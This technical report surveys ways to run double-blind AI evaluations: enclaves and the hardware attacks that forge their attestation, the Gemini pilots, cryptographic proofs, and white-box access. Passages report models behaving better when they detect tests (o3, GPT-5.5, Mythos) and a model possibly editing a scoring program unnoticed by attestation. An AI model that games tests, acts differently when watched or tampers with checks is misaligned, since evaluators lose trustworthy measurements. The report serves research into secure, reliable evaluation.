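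| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | Ability to read and change memory, and forged reports |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | A disk-encryption key and other data from a test machine |

The cost figures for the first two attacks come from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, and from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Earlier estimates put equipment of this kind at around $170,000.

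Forged reports are worse for an evaluation than stolen memory. With a key taken from one Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any software on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different machine while running GPU work unprotected. A provider and an evaluator could both do every check correctly and still send the weights and the 500 prompts to an ordinary server that somebody else can read. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without stealing a key, by giving their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. They could read another machine's memory only in TDX's default mode, but the forgery also worked in its stronger mode.

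Intel and AMD mostly replied that they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it noted that a stronger memory mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It kept to the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fixes for TEE.fail, and it gave the same answer about the technique behind Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. A fix would be difficult anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

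AMD is issuing updates against Mior and Skyfall, since both attacks work through software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. AMD planned to send server makers the remaining updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then depend on the operator to install them. An evaluator should therefore decide before a test which firmware versions it will accept, and refuse to send prompts to a server running an older one.

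### When one party runs the data centre

Intel and AMD's replies in effect advise customers to choose a trustworthy operator. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company can follow this advice, because the company has guards, locked racks and no particular interest in the hospital's records. But in a double-blind evaluation, the operator may be the party the secrets are meant to be hidden from. In the Gemini pilot, for example, Google owned both the model and the cloud.

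Attestation doesn't help with this, because it identifies the software on a machine, not who has physical access to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related problem, in which an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate enclave to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying the report. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks that if both machines run the same trustworthy software, the diversion is harmful only when someone can physically attack the second machine.

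Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. A customer can then check that the chip in the attestation report belongs to that organisation. In a prototype, this added about five milliseconds to verification. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud companies. These certificates would stop a thief from passing off a server in a garage as one in Google's data centre. They don't protect against the organisation that signs them, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to that organisation's machines from the analysis.

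Tamper-proof hardware could eventually protect against the owner as well. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing each AI chip, its memory and an open-source security processor in a case that wipes its keys when someone tries to open it. One use they list is running evaluations that keep both sides' secrets. But the proposal is for future chips, and they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

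For now, the parties' best option is a cloud company independent of both. An attack would then require a corrupt employee, or collusion between the operator and one of the parties. A cloud company that has invested in the provider, or that supplies most of the provider's computing power, would be a poor choice.

If the provider and evaluator can't find a neutral operator, the provider is a safer host than the evaluator. The weights are worth far more than 500 prompts, and anyone willing to steal them can afford a $159 device to attack the server. Hosting the test lets the provider keep the weights in buildings it already guards, but the evaluator has to trust the provider not to attack its own servers. For a large company, stealing the prompts is hardly worth the risk of a scandal, and the enclave still prevents an accidental leak through ordinary logs, which is more likely. An evaluator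 whose result could block a major release has more reason to worry, because the provider would have a strong incentive to look at the prompts.

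## What enclave pilots and prototypes have shown

Since 2024, researchers have moved from running a toy model on public data inside an enclave to testing a commercial model with unpublished prompts.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models. The test was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The trial involved no real secrets because the aim was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out together.

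In the setup described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, each organisation kept its asset (the model or the test questions) on its own server, next to a fake version that the other side could use to write code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, sent the proposed code to both organisations for approval. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, then fetched the model and the questions and ran the code. It sent the results to the researcher who had proposed the test, then shut down.

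With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on the code and approving it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the running time as "under two hours", which is consistent with OpenMined's timing but much less precise. Neither figure includes the time the organisations needed beforehand to get permission for the trial, although the team had named that as one of the things it wanted to assess.

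The trial protected the data but not the code. The external researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but few providers would accept it for a proprietary model. The team left hiding architectures and using GPU clusters for later work. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted a simple indicator, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

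### Attestable Audits

A Cambridge group, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tackled a problem that the 2024 trial had left alone: how customers can know that the model they use is the one that an evaluator tested. Their procedure has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the enclave compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
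2. The enclave runs the evaluator's code and data on the model. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and data to a single result, and publishes the statement in a public log.
3. When the provider later serves the model from an enclave, the enclave checks the model's hash against the log and signs each reply. A customer can then verify that the reply came from a model with that result.

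An ordinary API offers no such check. But the third step works only if the provider serves customers from enclaves. Each update would also need a new audit, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the researchers used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed it to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave.

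| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than a processor without one, but it cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger rented machine. Almost all of the prototype's slowdown relative to a GPU came from the lack of a GPU, not from the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure is for a processor that isn't running an enclave.

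The absolute cost is still small. At these rates, 500 replies of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours and cost $2.90, compared with four minutes and $0.06 on the GPU.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. The compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower than the full model on the GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the compression and a shorter context. An evaluator testing the compressed model for dangerous abilities could miss some that the full model has. The signed statement would not rule this out, because it would prove only that the compressed model was made from the full one.

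The prototype runs hidden code in a sandbox instead of checking it against an allowlist. The sandbox is a restricted area that should keep the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The prototype was an easy case, though, because Llama's code is public and one research group played every role. Amazon both designs the enclaves and operates the cloud, so if it were dishonest, it would not need to collude with a separate chip maker.

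Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break into only one of the enclaves.

### The Gemini pilots

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) outlines them. Two evaluators, the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models. PySyft again handled the approvals.

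AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to hazardous requests. No model had ever processed these prompts, which dealt with cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and they had not been widely shared even within the working groups that set the grading criteria, which included AVERI representatives. MLCommons, the consortium that runs AILuminate, had already used the same Google enclave service to test medical imaging models.

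The test ran on a single confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud, with Intel TDX and one 80-gigabyte H100. Google supplied the weights. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs, and had its own staff grade them. The staff must have received the individual replies to do this, although an overview diagram in the paper by Trask and colleagues shows the enclave sending the evaluator only aggregate metrics. Grading outside the enclave kept AVERI's judgements from Google. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

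Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues mention this pilot only briefly and don't say who decrypted or graded the outputs.

The paper reports no scores, number of prompts, running time or cost for either pilot. DeepMind's announcement refers readers to it for "methodology and findings", but the findings concern only the procedure. Scores would have helped in judging Gemini, and they could also have pointed to a leak if the model had done better on AILuminate prompts that had already passed through APIs than on the reserve prompts.

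The paper also describes no attempt to break into the enclave. The pilots are therefore good evidence that a double-blind test can run on a commercial model, but the argument that the prompts stayed secret depends on the design. All 30 authors work for organisations that took part in the pilots, and half work for Google.

If the protection held, AVERI could run the same reserve prompts on Google's next model and still treat them as unseen by Google. It couldn't do that if it had sent the prompts through an API.

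### What AVERI had to accept

Google did not replace the proprietary operations in its code for running Gemini, so AVERI had to accept code that it could not fully inspect or have fully checked against the allowlist. AVERI had to rely on the surrounding software to stop the hidden code from sending the prompts out. The pilot therefore does not show whether a provider can make the allowlist work for a proprietary model.

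Google also wrote the surrounding operating system. Its source code is open, Google publishes the hashes users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process, although they can't reproduce an individual build. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

These dependencies make it harder to rely on the assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker won't collude. The cloud operator was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from, and a dishonest Google might not have needed Intel's help. Google could have used its attestation service to certify altered software, or its staff could have attached one of the cheap devices that researchers have used to attack TDX.

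Nothing suggests that Google did either. The enclave still guarded against accidental leaks through ordinary logs. Google took less risk than AVERI because the weights stayed in Google's own cloud.

A more convincing pilot would use a cloud company independent of both sides and let the evaluator check the chip makers' signatures itself. The provider would then have to send its weights to another company's data centre, and Google has not yet shown that it would do that. The US standards agency NIST has announced plans to work with OpenMined on evaluations using PySyft, but the announcement includes no results.

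### The cost of confidential mode

Trask and colleagues write that their system runs with less than 5% overhead. They took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post about the H100 and did not measure it in the pilot. Later benchmarks broadly support a low figure for simple cases. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) reports an average performance loss below 10%, and close to zero for the largest model tested. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers the same combination of chips as the Gemini pilot. It reports a fairly steady loss of throughput, although the larger of two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with confidential mode on than with it off.

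Loading a model has a higher overhead, because the machine has to encrypt and decrypt all the weights on their way to the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by roughly 31–41%. The loading overhead recurs each time a model is loaded, so it affects an evaluator who compares twenty training snapshots more than one who sends 500 prompts to a single model. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, changes to software and configuration can remove most of the overhead during normal running, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

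The computation required is therefore a poor reason to refuse a double-blind test of a model that fits on one GPU. Trask and colleagues cite the 2024 trial as evidence that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, but approving a short program for GPT-2 is hardly comparable to reviewing a proprietary model's code. The time that lawyers and engineers spent on the Gemini pilots would be much better evidence. The pilots also ran into a mainly technical obstacle, since Google's engineers would have had to rewrite part of its code to satisfy the allowlist.

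### Would tampering stop the machine?

Trask and colleagues hope that enclaves could also make it safer to test advanced models for skills such as hacking. They speculate that the machine would halt if a model tampered with its weights, its sandbox or the software around it.

If a model working on a cyberattack task found a way to edit the scoring program, an attestation report requested a minute later would still contain the original hash, because the enclave measures software only as it loads. Probably nobody would request a report then, since Nvidia describes the attestation exchange as typically a one-time event at startup. Even a wrong hash would not shut anything down. The parties use the hash to decide whether to send their secrets, and by then they would already have sent them.

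Getting the effect that Trask and colleagues describe would require adding a monitor that keeps measuring during the test, runs where the model can't reach it, and can shut the machine down. This would work reasonably well for the weights and fixed programs, which shouldn't change during a test. An AI agent's working files are harder to check because they change with almost every command. The monitor would also miss a model that used a permitted tool to attack another computer, because such an attack need not alter any protected file. Until somebody builds and tests such a monitor, evaluators should not count attestation among the safeguards against a model that misbehaves.

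### Models spread over many chips

An 80-gigabyte H100 can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, with no memory left for the prompt. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and would need at least 25 of these GPUs. Nvidia's general release of confidential computing for the H100 supported only one GPU at a time. Newer chips encrypt the links between GPUs, which makes larger tests more practical. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next milestone.

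A cluster gives each party more to check. Every processor and GPU needs a valid report, and the parties have to know that the machines are connected to each other and not to an impostor. One compromised machine could expose the prompts or part of the weights.

Encrypted links also leave the timing and volume of traffic visible. The 2024 team warned that communication between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model, and called for research on this. The traffic might reveal the evaluator's secrets too. Many large models contain "experts", sections of the network, only a few of which process any given token. If the experts sit on different GPUs, an operator who can see which links are busy learns something about the text. A provider that runs the cluster could interpret the pattern especially well, because it knows what each expert responds to. Beers and Toner thought in 2025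 that scaling up would take a lot of engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed", which looks optimistic while this leak remains open.

A double-blind test also costs more than testing through an API, because it needs its own copy of the model, while an API spreads the expense of a loaded model over thousands of customers. With only 500 short prompts, 25 GPUs would spend more time loading the model and sitting idle during approvals than answering. The parties could reduce the waste by reviewing the code on a small dummy model and renting the full cluster only for the run.

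### Tests that need tools

The Gemini pilots used prompts and replies, but many tests of dangerous abilities give the model a long task and let it use a command line, a web browser or other computers. No trial so far has run this kind of test in an enclave, and the ban on outgoing messages interferes with many tools.

One option is to put the whole test environment inside the enclave, including a simulated network of computers for the model to attack. Nothing then has to leave the enclave, but the provider has to approve far more software. The allowlist is also unsuitable, because a command line is useful only if it can start programs and write files. A sandbox like the one in Attestable Audits would fit better. But a model that broke out of it would be on the same machine as its unencrypted weights, and the evaluator may be running the test because the model might be good at breaking out.

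The evaluator could instead leave the model in the enclave and run the tools on its own computers, linked to the enclave by an encrypted connection. It could then reuse an environment built for API tests, and the provider would see neither the commands nor their results. This connection carries much more data than a list of scores, but a cap on the data leaving the enclave can still protect the weights. Ten million tokens of text take up about 40 megabytes, or 0.002% of a two-terabyte model. The cloud operator would see when the model sends a command and roughly how long the command is, which may reveal the task's general structure.

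Under this arrangement, the parties have to decide where to run the provider's harness, which can greatly affect an agent's score. The evaluator has to accept more hidden code if the harness runs in the enclave, and the provider has to disclose the harness if it runs on the evaluator's computers.

Tests are harder to keep secret when the model has access to the live internet. A model that searches for help with a task may type part of the task into a search engine, and the enclave can't control what the search company stores. Evaluators can give the model saved copies of web pages instead, but then they learn less about what it could do with the live internet.

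## Cryptographic proofs and computation on hidden data

An enclave protects its secrets only while nobody breaks the hardware. Cryptographic methods rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so they can protect a secret even from the owner of the computer. But they are much slower than enclaves, and each method hides different information.

| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What stays visible |
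|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Weights or a test suite, until their owner discloses them | Everyone else | That the owner has fixed them |
| Hashed answer key | Answers | Anyone who can't guess them | The questions, to everyone |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | The evaluator and the public | The prompts, to the provider |
| Secure multi-party computation | Weights and prompts | The evaluator and the provider, respectively | The architecture and the agreed result |
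| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and replies | The provider | The replies, to the evaluator |

### Commitments

A commitment fixes a secret without disclosing it. The owner of a secret x picks a random number r and publishes

c = H(x, r)

where H is a hash function. To open the commitment later, the owner discloses x and r, and anyone can recompute c.

As a toy example, let H(x, r) be the remainder when 31x + r is divided by 101, with r between 0 and 100. An evaluator who commits to x = 42 with r = 17 publishes c = 6. The provider learns nothing about x from this, because for every x there is one r that gives 6. But the evaluator could later claim to have chosen x = 43, because 43 with r = 87 also gives 6. Real hash functions make finding a second pair impractical.

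Before the cyberattack test, the evaluator can publish a commitment c_T = H(T, r_T), where T is a file with the 500 prompts, the answer key and the scoring code. The provider can publish c_M = H(W, r_M) for the weights W. Then the evaluator can't swap prompts after seeing the replies, and the provider can't later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. The provider won't want to open c_M in public, but it can open it inside an enclave that checks the loaded weights against c_M. In an API test, c_M alone doesn't show that the replies came from W.

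Commitments also help an auditor check the quality of a secret test. In a procedure that Rajore and colleagues describe, the evaluator commits to each item separately, the auditor picks 100 at random, and the evaluator opens those. If fewer than 95% of the items are good, the chance that all 100 pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. However, this reveals a fifth of a 500-prompt test to the auditor. A dishonest evaluator could also show the auditor a good test and run a different one on the model, unless the run uses the same commitments.

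### Hashed answer keys

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing a dangerous test with its answers hashed. A developer can then test its own model without sending it anywhere, and readers don't get a list of correct answers about bioweapons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write questions and hash their answers, mixing the text of the question into each hash.
2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and hash those answers in the same way.
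3. The auditor drops questions with too few answers or with hashes that don't match. The auditor never needs to see an answer.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer hashes its model's answers and looks for matches.

A commitment contains a secret random number, which stops outsiders from testing guesses. A hashed answer key can't contain one, because developers have to be able to check answers themselves. Anyone can hash possible answers until one matches. This takes at most four guesses for a question with four options, and at most 100 million for an eight-digit number.

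Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash, which takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying every answer to the multiple-choice question then takes about four minutes. Finding the eight-digit number could take 190 years on one core, but only a week on 10,000 cores, at a cost of about $83,000 if a core-hour is assumed to cost five cents. Hashing the question together with the answer forces an attacker to start again for each question. But a language model can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers. If the right one is among its first 100 suggestions, a single core can find it in less than two hours.

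The method also requires answers with only one correct spelling, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single character changes the whole hash. It would not work for the 500 cyberattack prompts, where the evaluator has to judge whether a reply is useful. The questions stay readable, so a provider can train on them, and they may draw attention to dangerous topics. The method does not stop a developer from lying about its score, though Bricman suggested that zero-knowledge proofs might one day do so.

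### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince others that a computation on hidden weights gave a particular output. To make one, the provider first has to express every step of the computation as equations. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, do this for rounding. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the provider supplies a remainder r and shows that

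2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 9 and c = 4, the correct answer b = 2 gives r = 6, which is allowed. A false claim that b = 3 would need r = −2, which is not allowed.

Running a large model produces billions of such equations. The proof system encodes them as polynomials, which the verifier checks at a random point instead of checking each equation. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at most at d points. If d is a billion and the point is drawn from 2¹²⁴ numbers, a false claim has less than one chance in 10²⁸ of passing. Random masking terms keep the disclosed values from revealing the weights.

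South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to evaluations. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth with the verifier. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. The provider converts the model into a fixed set of equations and generates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
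2. It runs the model on a public test in the normal way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. For each input x, it proves that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) gives the output y.
4. It publishes the proofs, or combines them into a single proof of the overall score that keeps the individual outputs private.

A customer who later doubts a reply can demand a proof for it and check that H(W) is the same as for the tested model. The provider can therefore send the reply immediately and produce the proof afterwards. Such a proof shows only that the tested model could have given the reply.

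An evaluator can save money by demanding proofs for only some replies, chosen at random after all of them have arrived. If the provider used a different model for 50 of 500 replies, demanding proofs for 30 randomly chosen replies would have about a 96% chance of exposing this.

In 2024, cryptographic proofs took too much time and storage to be practical. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters. Each token took 2,781 seconds to prove and 2.7 seconds to check, and the key for making proofs took up 219 gigabytes. At that rate, proving 500 replies of 100 tokens would have taken one machine 4.4 years.

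The proofs also reveal the general type of architecture, and they don't hide the test from the provider, which has to read the prompts to run the model and make the proofs. South and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could stay private if its owner published only a hash of it, but that would hide the prompts only from the public.

### ZkAudit and questions about training

ZkAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also lets users audit how a provider trained its model. The provider commits to its training data and final weights and proves, step by step, that training on this data produced those weights. A user then sends an audit function. The provider computes it and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

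The researchers tried this on small models: a recommender system and versions of the image classifier MobileNet v2, the full-size version of which has about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while checking took about 10 milliseconds. The costs of the audits varied widely:

| Audit | Cost |
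|---|---|
| Whether a recommender ranks an item unfairly low, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a copyrighted one | $108 |
| How a recommender's behaviour changes if it is trained differently | $8,456 |

An evaluator might want F to check whether the training data contains the 500 prompts. But the provider has to see F to compute it, so the evaluator would have to disclose the prompts. The audit is therefore suitable for tests that the evaluator has already retired. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't detect data manipulated to make the model misbehave.

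Later work has extended proofs of training to language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512-token challenge for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. Spot checks are practical at this speed, but proving the largest model's training on a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware.

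### Computing on data that neither side discloses

With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider can see the prompts. Secure multi-party computation hides them from the provider by having the provider and the evaluator run the model together, each on its own computer, with both sides' secrets scrambled.

The hard part is multiplication. Suppose the provider's secret weight is 7, the evaluator's secret number is 5, and both parties keep only remainders after dividing by 101. In a common method, a preparatory step chooses two random numbers, say a = 40 and b = 62, and computes their product, 56. It splits each of these three numbers into two random shares that add up to it and gives one share to each party. The parties then disclose d = 7 − a = 68 and e = 5 − b = 44. These don't reveal either party's secret to the other, because a and b are random. The product is

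7 × 5 = d·e + d·b + e·a + a·b = 63 + 75 + 43 + 56 = 237, which leaves 35.

Each party uses its shares of a, b and ab to calculate a share of the answer, and the two shares give 35 only when added together. The parties keep these shares separate and use them in the next calculation. A language model needs billions of multiplications, and although real systems handle many at once, the parties still have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

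Rajore and colleagues built their platform, TRUCE, for five situations. The evaluator may trust the provider and use its API. The model may be public, so that the evaluator can run it. Both sides may trust a third party, or a secure enclave. If they trust none of these, they can use multi-party computation. In 2024, the researchers measured the last three options with Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on Nvidia H100 GPUs:

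| Method | Time per question | Data exchanged for 5,153 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB |
| Confidential GPU | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.27 seconds | 199,000 GB |

Confidential mode added about 1% to the running time, while multi-party computation took 232 times as long. Even so, 500 questions would take only 1.7 hours over the 24-gigabit connection between the researchers' two machines. The traffic is harder to manage, at about 39 gigabytes per question. Over a one-gigabit connection, the same questions would take nearly two days.

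These figures are for questions that need only one pass through the model, and they assume that both parties follow the protocol. A dishonest provider could put different weights into the computation. Protocols that withstand cheating need even more traffic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that using one to train an image classifier with just eight layers could require five petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees. The evaluator also has to know the model's architecture.

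With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts the prompts with its own key, the provider alone runs the model on the encrypted prompts, and only the evaluator can decrypt the result. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) presents Themis, a system that ran an eight-billion-parameter model on 128 tokens of encrypted text. This took about six minutes on one H100, 4.5 times faster than an earlier system on the same hardware.

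That is close to the current limit. The 2026 survey *From Models to Services* notes that most tests of these two methods stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters. It cites a three-party system that needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters.

### Proofs for large models

Zero-knowledge proofs have improved much faster. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called them infeasible for large models. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes a faster alternative, in which the provider commits to the numbers the model computes and then reveals a few chosen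 at random. Such a proof takes milliseconds to make but discloses some of the weights.

Checking a random sample of the computation can also make proofs feasible for larger models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved five of them in 21 minutes, using text of at most eight tokens. Only three of the five were chosen at random, so a provider that tampered with a single chunk other than the two fixed ones would escape detection about 98% of the time.

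In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve. FlashProve works with a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve hides the weights and can prove about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

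By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply, the one the model considers most likely. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. Solberg's own system covers complete replies, including any random choice of tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, it proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, and 40 tests of 500 prompts each would reach that number. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

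Both systems produce proofs about a slightly altered version of the original model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, so their results can vary with the order in which a GPU adds the numbers. The proof systems need repeatable results, so they convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of its model differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For the proof to be useful to customers, the evaluator should test the whole-number version, and the provider has to offer customers that version too.

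### What is practical now

The table applies the published speeds to a test of 500 prompts.

| Method | Model size | Work for 500 prompts | What it covers | Can the provider read the prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation (TRUCE) | 7 billion | 1.7 hours and 19,000 GB of traffic | One pass per prompt | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 51 hours on one GPU | One pass per prompt | No |
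| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1.3 hours on one GPU | One token per prompt | Yes |
| Solberg's system | 32 billion | 13 hours on one GPU, about $32 | Sequences of 4,096 tokens | Yes |

An evaluator can therefore use cryptography to hide a multiple-choice test from the provider of a small model. Tests that require written replies are much harder to hide, because the model needs another pass for every token. If each pass under homomorphic encryption took six minutes, 500 replies of 100 tokens would take about seven months on one GPU. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Tests in which an AI agent works through millions of tokens are impractical for now.

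Proofs are practical for much larger models, and they can show whether the model an evaluator tested is the one customers get, which an ordinary API test cannot. The provider could commit to its weights before the test, prove that a random sample of the replies came from those weights, and later give customers proofs against the same commitment. The evaluator would still have to treat the prompts as exposed and keep others in reserve. The proof also covers only the model, so a provider could still use weaker filters with customers than it used in the test.

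Scaling up further will require a lot of storage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, needs about 32 bytes per parameter for the encoded weights, or 32 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. This is 16 times the size of the original weights at two bytes each, but a company that can run such a model can afford it.

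## Inspecting a model's internals on the provider's systems

Cryptographic proofs can show that a reply came from a particular model, but they don't let an evaluator inspect the model's internals. To do that without receiving the weights, the evaluator has to run its tools on systems that host the model, either by connecting remotely or by working in the provider's offices.

### Why outputs are not enough

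Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers can't edit a model's reasoning in this way through an ordinary API.

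A model can also suspect it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview by studying the model's internal activations. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5%. The second figure depends on how well the method reads activations, which is hard to check.

Some evaluators already see more than a model's outputs. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a scenario in which high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its skills. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these runs and in none of the control runs. Access to activations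 is much rarer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described it as highly limited and wrote that outside access generally depends on the developer's discretion.

### Reading and steering a model remotely

In the simplest arrangement, the provider runs the model and offers an interface that accepts certain requests. The evaluator might ask for the activations at layer 40, or ask the server to change them before the model continues. The server carries out the request and returns the result.

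For a toy example, suppose a layer produces two numbers per token instead of thousands. The evaluator runs some prompts that look like tests and others that look like ordinary use. The average activations are (4, 3) for the first group and (1, −1) for the second. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The evaluator can now score any activation a by calculating

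s = u · a

The average test prompt scores 4.8 and the average ordinary prompt −0.2. A new prompt with the activation (3, 1) scores 2.6, just above the midpoint of 2.3, which suggests that the model represents the prompt as a likely test.

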